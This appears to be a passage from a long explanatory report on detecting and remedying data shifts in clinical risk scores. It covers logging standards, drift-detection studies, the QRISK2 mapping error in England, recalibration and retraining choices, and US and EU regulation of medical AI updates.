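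Monitoring AUROC would not have revealed the problem either. AUROC averaged 0.875 in the simulation, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data, while the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. When the team added up the predictions to estimate the number of beds needed each day, the error rose from almost zero to more than seven beds.

### What a log has to record

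Clalit's team could estimate the effect of the new kit because it could rerun the model on past data. MedLog, the standard log that Noori and colleagues propose, is meant to make this possible for any medical AI system. It records each model run in nine fields, shown here with entries for the woman with heart failure.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, log version, times of data retrieval and calculation | Tuesday, 6:10 |
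| Model instance | The model, its version and links to its documentation | Six-month mortality score, version 2 |
| User identity | The person or software that started the calculation | The hospital's scheduled morning run |
| Target identity | The patient or other subject of the prediction | Her record number |
| Inputs | The data given to the model | Albumin 32, age 78, heart failure "yes" |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Intermediate results, such as each input's contribution | Contribution of albumin |
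| Outputs | What users receive | 17%, above the threshold |
| Outcomes | Later actions and events, where known | Referral on Wednesday |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | "She looks no worse than yesterday" |

The software writes the first five fields when a calculation starts and adds the others as they become available, so a record exists even if the calculation fails. A sudden rise in failed calculations is an early warning that the inputs may have changed.

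The log must record the inputs as the model received them, because the patient's record may change later. A laboratory may correct a result, and coders add diagnoses after discharge. The software may also have used a stale value, or replaced a missing value with a normal one that never appears in the chart. An analyst who reconstructs the inputs from the record months later could get a different score and be unable to explain the difference.

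Research databases can also differ from live records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for running researchers' models in the live records of Stanford's hospital. Developers train the models on a research database that is several processing steps away from the live one, so the software has to map one to the other. The system stores every prediction with its inputs, and a separate program adds the outcome once it is known. Staff could compare the stored inputs with the research database to find mapping errors that neither source would reveal alone.

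MedLog also allows a record to contain a reference to the data instead of a copy, which saves space and protects privacy. This makes sense for a scan, but a reference to an albumin result may later lead to a corrected value instead of the one the score used. A mortality score typically has a few dozen inputs, so copying them takes little space. The log would be more useful if it also held the laboratory's name and its code for the method, because a reader can't tell from an albumin result of 32 which method produced it.

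Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could save storage by logging only a sample of cases, or by recording more detail when a case seems risky. They acknowledge that this could bias the log toward cases that someone already considers unusual. The saved storage would not justify that bias when the log is used to detect input shifts, because the charts must include ordinary patients for comparison. They also propose a minimal version for poorer countries that records only the header, model and outputs. A clinic could use it to chart scores and flags, but could not trace a change to an input.

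### Tests of detection methods on hospital data

The Toronto study *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* is the most directly relevant test of detection methods for a mortality score. Every 24 hours, its model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team tested several detectors on artificial shifts added to the data. The best detector ran patients' data through a classifier and compared the classifier's outputs between two periods using maximum mean discrepancy, a two-sample test that can handle many variables together.

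The team then looked for real changes. The detector missed an upgrade to a high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals in February 2015. It did find shifts at another hospital, caused by changes in how often staff ordered tests for BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots).

One explanation is that troponin had little influence on the predictions. The detector uses only a classifier's outputs, so it can't detect changes that don't affect them. This reduces unimportant alarms, but it also means the result isn't evidence that troponin itself had stayed the same. A chart of troponin results might have shown the upgrade clearly.

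Detection also depended on the length of the comparison period. The team found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time. A long window averages out a short disturbance, while a short one contains fewer patients and so misses small changes.

The shifts in BNP and D-dimer testing coincided with a 0.12 fall in AUROC among patients with respiratory disease, but the paper is inconsistent about which test changed in 2015 and which in 2018. It reports that, during the pandemic, updating the model after each alarm raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving it alone. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model without updates must have scored at most 0.56, which seems implausible. The study is better evidence that such detectors can find changes in hospital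 data than of how much acting on the alarms would help patients.

Performance checks can miss changes that an input monitor would find. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detectors on X-rays from when COVID-19 appeared, and concluded that a model's performance is a poor proxy for changes in the data. How well the detectors worked depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

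Sometimes inputs change without harming a score's performance, and a performance check correctly raises no alarm. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* applied control charts to a live tool that guides the use of blood cultures. Between October 2021 and September 2022, neither AUROC nor the accuracy of the predicted risks crossed a control limit. During that time, treatment protocols changed from month to month, and the patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. An input monitor would probably have raised alarms that year, and staff would have investigated them without finding any harm to the tool's performance.

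### The argument for formal tests, and what they would cost

Only 9% of AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They describe current monitoring as manual and sporadic, and argue that hospitals should instead use hypothesis tests with known error rates.

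Their proposal has two stages. A hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ, which it sets in advance:

H₀: M_before − M_after ≤ τ

H₁: M_before − M_after > τ

The software gives an alarm only if the evidence against H₀ is strong enough. To set τ, the hospital must decide how large a loss would matter to patients, so a tiny but statistically significant decline no longer causes an alarm. For the many tests that run in parallel, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the share of alarms that are false.

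The second stage needs outcomes, so it again involves a six-month wait. Dolin and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as an earlier outcome or a laboratory result that predicts the later one. Deaths within 30 days could substitute for six-month mortality, but they would mainly reflect the sickest patients. A laboratory result would be a bad substitute if the laboratory had changed. Dolin and colleagues also suggest choosing the patients whose outcomes would be most informative. This helps when someone has to read charts to establish a diagnosis, but it does not shorten the wait for mortality data.

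Formal tests also depend on assumptions that hospital data often violate. The basic versions assume that observations within each period are independent, but a hospital may score the same patient every day. A thousand scores from 200 patients contain less information than one score from each of 1,000 patients, so a test that ignores the repeats gives false alarms more often than its stated rate. The test for covariate shift also assumes that the risk for given inputs has stayed the same, which is false after a change like the new albumin method.

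Dolin and colleagues recognise that a hospital has to balance false alarms against detection delay, the number of known outcomes it needs, and how finely it divides its patients. Their paper is an argument and does not measure how long detection takes in a real hospital. Clalit's delay of a few months is a real example, but a single case with no reported false-alarm rate gives other hospitals little basis for planning.

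A published alarm level tuned on one group of patients may be too sensitive, or not sensitive enough, for another. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used synthetic data for 16 disease-prediction tasks to test CUSUM charts that tracked differences in error rates between groups of patients. At the standard alarm level, the charts gave 27 false alarms and missed 8 shifts. Nearly all of the missed shifts came from different random samples of simulated patients than the false alarms did, and the disease made much less difference.

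In live use at the intensive care unit in Bern, a CUSUM chart tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026 the difference reached 0.311, and the chart briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think small numbers of patients caused the spike, which is plausible because the whole pilot included only 64 women. A hospital can estimate a planned chart's false-alarm rate by running it on data from a past year with no known changes. The hospital can then estimate how long the chart would take to detect a change by adding an artificial shift to the same data, such as lowering albumin by 4 grams per litre.

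## What an organisation should do before and after a shift

A chart that compares each month's data with the previous month's cannot reveal a constant error. QRISK2, the British score for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, had such an error for up to seven years. This was not AI drift, because QRISK2 is a conventional formula and the cause was a standing fault in code mapping. But a detailed public record describes how the organisations involved stopped the tool, repaired it and reviewed the patients.

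### The QRISK2 error in England

ClinRisk developed the QRISK2 calculator, and TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system that about 2,600 general practices used. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's account of the fault, which is that some clinical codes were already missing from the tool before TPP built it in. TPP then made mistakes in matching QRISK2's codes to SystmOne's, which come from a different coding system.

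The mapping errors affected scores when the calculator filled in its form from the patient's record. In a letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, NHS England warned that these pre-filled scores might have been wrong since 2009. The errors had no effect if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, and the QRISK2 website was also unaffected. A practice could therefore have found the fault in any of those years by typing in the details of a few dozen patients and comparing the results with the pre-filled scores.

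TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and practices learned of their scale on April 29. The calculator stayed in use until May, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, directed TPP to disable it. According to GP leaders quoted in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies for some months before that. Doctors who opened the disabled tool saw a message directing them to the website. TPP worked with the MHRA and the NHS's information centre to create new mappings, and the tool returned in June after external validation.

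The first lists of affected patients went back only to October 2015. By June, TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice, and Pulse later reported a figure closer to 300,000. MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to these patients low. That is consistent with the large number affected, because tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. A small error matters mainly for patients near a treatment threshold, which for statins was a ten-year risk of 10% (20% until 2014). TPP expected only a "handful" to have to see their GP again. Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, told Pulse that the number could be quite high, because any doctor who had based a decision on a wrong score would need to discuss it with the patient.

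NHS England advised practices to start with patients who were not on statins and whose new score was 20% or more, then those whose new score had risen to between 10% and 20%. The third group was patients taking statins despite a new score below 10%. The last was patients with untreated high blood pressure whose new score would have justified treating it.

Nobody could work out the error's exact effect from the new scores, because the software calculated them from each patient's latest data, and part of any change came from ageing or new illnesses. Statins had also lowered cholesterol in the patients taking them, so their scores without the drug were unknown. NHS England suggested that these patients could either continue the drug or try stopping it and have their risk checked every year.

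In June 2016, half of the practices had not begun their reviews. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) then offered them £6.50 per affected patient, funded by TPP. For 300,000 patients, that would come to £1.95 million. Practices had to declare how many patients they had assessed and how many needed a consultation to update their treatment. No national total of these declarations appears to be public, and the form did not include the number of patients who had started or stopped a drug.

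The number of treatments that the error changed is therefore unknown. It may be well below the number of wrong scores, because *Statin initiations and QRISK2 scoring in UK general practice* (2017) found that most patients who started statins had no QRISK2 score on record.

### Precautions before a change

A hospital needs an inventory of its scores and every input each one uses. For the six-month mortality score in the invented case, the entry for albumin would give the laboratory's code and method, the unit, the time window and the value the software substitutes when there is no result. The inventory would also list the tools that use the score, such as the palliative care team's list and the machine-written summaries. A laboratory manager who plans to change the albumin test could then look up which scores the change would affect.

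Each score also needs a named owner. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a committee whose members understand both the software and its clinical use, and who work through a checklist with the developer. A committee that meets once a month cannot respond promptly to a laboratory change, so the owner should have the authority to pause the score between meetings.

Finlayson and colleagues match precautions to the kind of change:

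| Change | Who can give warning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New measuring device or test | The committee, by asking in advance; clinicians | Check the score's output; retrain or adjust if needed |
| New record system | IT staff | Review the mappings beforehand; watch inputs and outputs afterwards |
| New standard set of test orders | Hospital leaders and clinical departments | Redefine the input or retrain |
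| New coding practice | Clinical and administrative staff | Monitor accuracy and calibration; retrain if needed |
| New clinical setting | The committee | Run the score silently first |
| New disease | Clinicians | Depending on the cause, retrain or switch off for a time |

They also ask clinicians to report mapping errors and models that have started to behave differently. In the albumin case, however, a month's warning of the switch from the laboratory would help more than closer attention from ward staff.

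With that notice, the hospital can calculate the score twice for the same patients, once with each test method, and show clinicians only the score from the established method. In the earlier example of a new test that reads 50 units higher, the hospital would learn before the switch, without waiting for data on deaths, that the number of flagged patients would rise from 96 to 158 per 1,000.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing clinical AI, adds some practices from software engineering. Every rule has a version number and a change log, staff can return to the previous version, and an update has to pass regression tests before it runs silently. A regression test reruns a fixed set of cases after each change and compares the results with the expected ones. A test using invented patients, each with one relevant diagnosis code, could have caught the QRISK2 fault before the calculator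 reached any practice. It would not catch a new albumin method, because the stored cases contain fixed albumin values, not blood samples that the laboratory measures again.

### When to pause a score

In the QRISK2 case, the calculator kept producing scores for at least several days after practices learned of the error. A hospital can avoid such a delay by deciding in advance when to pause a score. For example, it might do so whenever an input arrives in the wrong unit, or when a test run moves more than 2% of patients across the threshold. The new test in the example would move 6%, enough to trigger a pause.

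The right rule for pausing a score depends on how much harm the pause could do. A decision about statins can wait, and the website was a ready substitute. Pausing a deterioration alert is riskier, because the results from New Jersey suggest that such alerts may save lives. A hospital could instead use the National Early Warning Score, which staff can add up by hand without laboratory results. If a mortality score is paused, the palliative care team could return to referrals from the wards. In each case, the software should keep calculating the paused score in the background so that the owner can check whether a repair has worked.

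Clinicians need to know which dates and patients the error affects, whether scores are too high or too low, by roughly how much, and what to use in the meantime. A general warning of possible inaccuracy, like the pop-ups in SystmOne, does not help a doctor decide whether to trust a score. The organisation's notice should also cover machine-written summaries and other documents that quote the score.

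### Choosing a remedy

Repairing the input is the most direct remedy for a measurement or mapping error. If the new albumin method reads 4 grams per litre lower throughout, the software can add 4 before it calculates the score. The chart should still show the laboratory's actual result. The software must correct only results from the new method, because for months some patients' latest albumin will still come from the old one. Adding 4 to an old result of 36 would put 40 into the formula and make the patient's score too low.

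This does not work for every input, as the example of a troponin result recorded only as "positive" or "negative" showed.

Recalibration leaves the inputs alone and adjusts the result:

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × ln(p_old / (1 − p_old))

Here p_old is the score's original output and p_new is the adjusted one. The number a moves all predictions up or down, and b spreads them out or draws them together. If the new test has added 0.3 to every patient's weighted sum, setting a = −0.3 and b = 1 corrects this, so a patient's predicted risk returns from 10.9% to 8.3%.

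An analyst normally estimates a and b from patients whose outcomes are known, which for this score means waiting six months. Even then, with 1,000 patients and 45 deaths, the estimate of a would have a typical chance error of about 0.16, half the size of the correction. The analyst can get a more precise answer much sooner from the laboratory's paired samples.

Recalibration also cannot change which patients a percentile cut-off flags, because it keeps them in the same order as long as b is positive. It could have corrected the average prediction of the veterans' score that Kolla and colleagues studied, but not the fall in the score's positive predictive value.

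Moving the threshold is quicker and needs no outcome data. In the example, raising it from 10% to 13.0% brings the number of flagged patients back to 96 per 1,000. However, all the probabilities that the score displays or passes to other tools remain too high.

Recalibrating and moving the threshold both fail when only some sites have shifted. Suppose again that only half of the clinics switch to the new test, this time with a fixed threshold. The table shows how many patients are flagged per 1,000. The correct number for each group is 96. In the last row, the threshold rises just enough to bring the overall number back to 96.

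| Remedy | All clinics have the new test | Half do: clinics with the new test | Half do: clinics with the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 158 | 96 |
| Repair the input | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Recalibrate all scores together | 96 | 122 | 72 |
| Raise the threshold for everyone | 96 | 121 | 71 |

Recalibrating the score on everyone together corrects the overall average, but clinics with the old test, which previously had the right number of flags, now have a quarter too few. A hospital that checked only the overall calibration would think it had solved the problem.

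Retraining the model on recent patients is appropriate when the relationship between the inputs and risk has changed, for example because of a new treatment or documentation habit. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals repeatedly validate and adjust models on their own patients, and acknowledges that this may take more resources than a single validation followed by surveillance. Retraining also requires outcomes from after the change, which the score's own effect on care can distort.

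Retraining also cannot restore information that the records have lost. In the earlier example of an AI scribe, the heart failure code came to cover equal numbers of severe cases, with a 30% risk of death, and mild cases, with a 15% risk. A retrained score gives them all 22.5%. The total number of predicted deaths is now correct, but the severely ill patients have a lower score than before the scribe was introduced. To tell the two groups apart, the developers would have to add an input that measures severity.

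Withdrawing the score is reasonable if none of these remedies works, or if nobody uses it. If the score still feeds another tool, the organisation should first make sure that tool can handle its absence, because it may treat the missing value as normal.

### Reviewing the affected patients

Correcting a score does not undo the decisions made with the wrong one. If the hospital has logged the inputs, it can recalculate each past score with only the faulty value changed, then list the patients who crossed the threshold solely because of the error. Practices could not do this recalculation in the QRISK2 review.

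An organisation should usually start with the patients the score missed, as NHS England advises. If the score uses a percentile cut-off and half the clinics have moved to a new test, these are the patients who dropped off the list at clinics still using the old test. A wrongly flagged patient may need only a corrected record, unless someone has withheld treatment because of the score.

An organisation has much less time to review affected patients after an error in a mortality score than after one in QRISK2. The payment scheme for reviewing QRISK2 patients began ten months after TPP found the error. Some of the patients missed by a score that predicts death within six months would have died in that time.

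### AEGIS, a set of rules for updates

Some of these decisions can be written as rules that software applies. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for manufacturers who update medical AI. Each time new data arrive, the software retrains the model and separately assesses whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version in use is still safe. The table gives the main rules from the paper's test on sepsis data. For the new version, the software checks these rules from top to bottom.

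| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject the new version | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Send it for clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or sensitivity more than 1.5 points below the original model's |
| Approve it with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 |
| Approve it | No earlier rule applies |
| Alarm about the version in use | It performs too poorly on the new data, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

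The drift score comes from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 inputs. The new version's sensitivity and specificity come from a fixed benchmark set of patients.

Over 11 rounds, the rules produced every kind of result. In the last round, Afdideh and colleagues corrupted both the inputs and the outcomes, and the new version's sensitivity fell to 43%. The software rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the one in use. The researchers designed the later rounds to trigger particular results, so these rounds confirm that the software follows its rules but not that it would detect an unplanned change.

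Their comparison of real patients from two hospitals is a better test. The drift score never reached 0.30 with batches of 100 patients from the second hospital, but it did in 11% of batches of 200 and in all batches of 500. Batches from the first hospital caused no false alarms. At the pace of the BEACON pilot in Bern, an intensive care unit would need about seven months to collect data on 500 patients.

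A change to a single laboratory test might not trigger these rules. The published drift scores match the share of the 34 inputs that had shifted (0.412, for example, is 14 out of 34). If the score is calculated this way, one changed input adds only 0.03, or more if several inputs come from the same test. The new albumin method would then leave the drift score far below 0.30, although it might still lower the performance of the version in use enough to raise an alarm.

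The fixed benchmark could also lead the rules to reject an update that the hospital needs, because a model retrained to suit the new albumin method should do worse on benchmark patients whose albumin was measured with the old one. Something similar may have happened in a second test, on brain scans. The software rejected five versions in a row because they did worse on the benchmark than the last approved version. Four of them also had results on incoming scans, and all four scored higher than the approved version had, although each round used different scans.

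Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and acknowledge that the drift score does not detect concept shift. They did not test the system in live use. They suggest combining it with committee review like Duke Health's, which would help with both problems because a person can notice that the benchmark is out of date.

### Who is obliged to do what

In the United States, many mortality scores probably need no device review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains a 2016 law that excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the software does not analyse medical images or signals, as the law firm Cooley describes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). On the other three, *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, from the law firm Katten, says software is likely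 to be exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and makes its reasoning clear enough for a clinician to evaluate.

A six-month mortality score that lists its inputs and suggests considering a referral fits that description fairly well. A sepsis alert that requires action within minutes does not, because FDA doubts that a clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation when time is critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still has not defined "time critical". A score hidden inside a larger tool may also not qualify, since a clinician who never sees it cannot review its basis. The guidance is not binding, and whether a particular product qualifies depends on its intended use.

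For scores that are medical devices, FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which states which software changes they may make and how they will test them. Once FDA has approved the plan, changes within its limits need no new submission. The plan covers changes to the product, but an input shift can begin in a hospital's laboratory without any change to the product. Rotalinti et al. (2026) note that even a technology that improves measurement accuracy may undermine the assumptions behind a device's original authorisation.

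The FDA's database of adverse events is a poor safeguard against this. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others of 943 events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review found that drift goes unreported because it does not count as an adverse event. A gradual loss of accuracy across thousands of patients would therefore not be reported, though a death after a missed alert might be.

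The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and evaluate data on their products after launch. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that they need a written surveillance plan, and that a substantial change to the software can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including monitoring and control of data. It requires no new assessment for changes the manufacturer documented in advance. However, Afdideh and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a substantial change, and no European procedure yet matches the American plan. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August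 2, 2028.

*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* argues that the American regulatory approach allows faster recalibration and the European one makes responsibility clearer. Faster recalibration helps with an input shift only if someone has noticed the shift and knows whose job it is to respond.

The QRISK2 case is a British precedent for the regulator's role. The MHRA investigated a conventional calculator inside a record system, had it disabled and helped create the new mappings. American hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI, as well as a risk management framework from NIST, the standards agency. *ClinGuard* treats all three as influences on what hospitals buy.

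### The vendor's part and the hospital's

Device law mostly regulates manufacturers, but a manufacturer cannot see a laboratory's plans, and a hospital often cannot see the formula or the mapping table. Both gaps mattered in England. No practice could have repaired the mappings, and few would have noticed a pattern among their 100 or so affected patients. TPP could correct the calculator for everyone and produce patient lists for all 2,600 practices, but only the practices could decide whether to change a patient's treatment.

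A purchase contract can divide the work in the same way. The vendor would disclose the inputs and mappings, give notice of updates and supply the recorded inputs of each score. The hospital would report changes in its laboratory, coding and patients, and check the score's results locally. The contract should also settle who pays for a review. GP representatives had to press for compensation after the QRISK2 error, and the payments began long after practices had received their lists.

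Hospitals can also report errors to ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation that in 2026 opened its reporting network specifically to problems with AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI accepts near misses and passes confirmed hazards on to manufacturers and regulators. A hospital could therefore report a faulty mapping that it caught before any patient was harmed, which might alert others with the same software.

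ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% did not know whether they had. 9% said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and covers all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence of how often risk scores fail.
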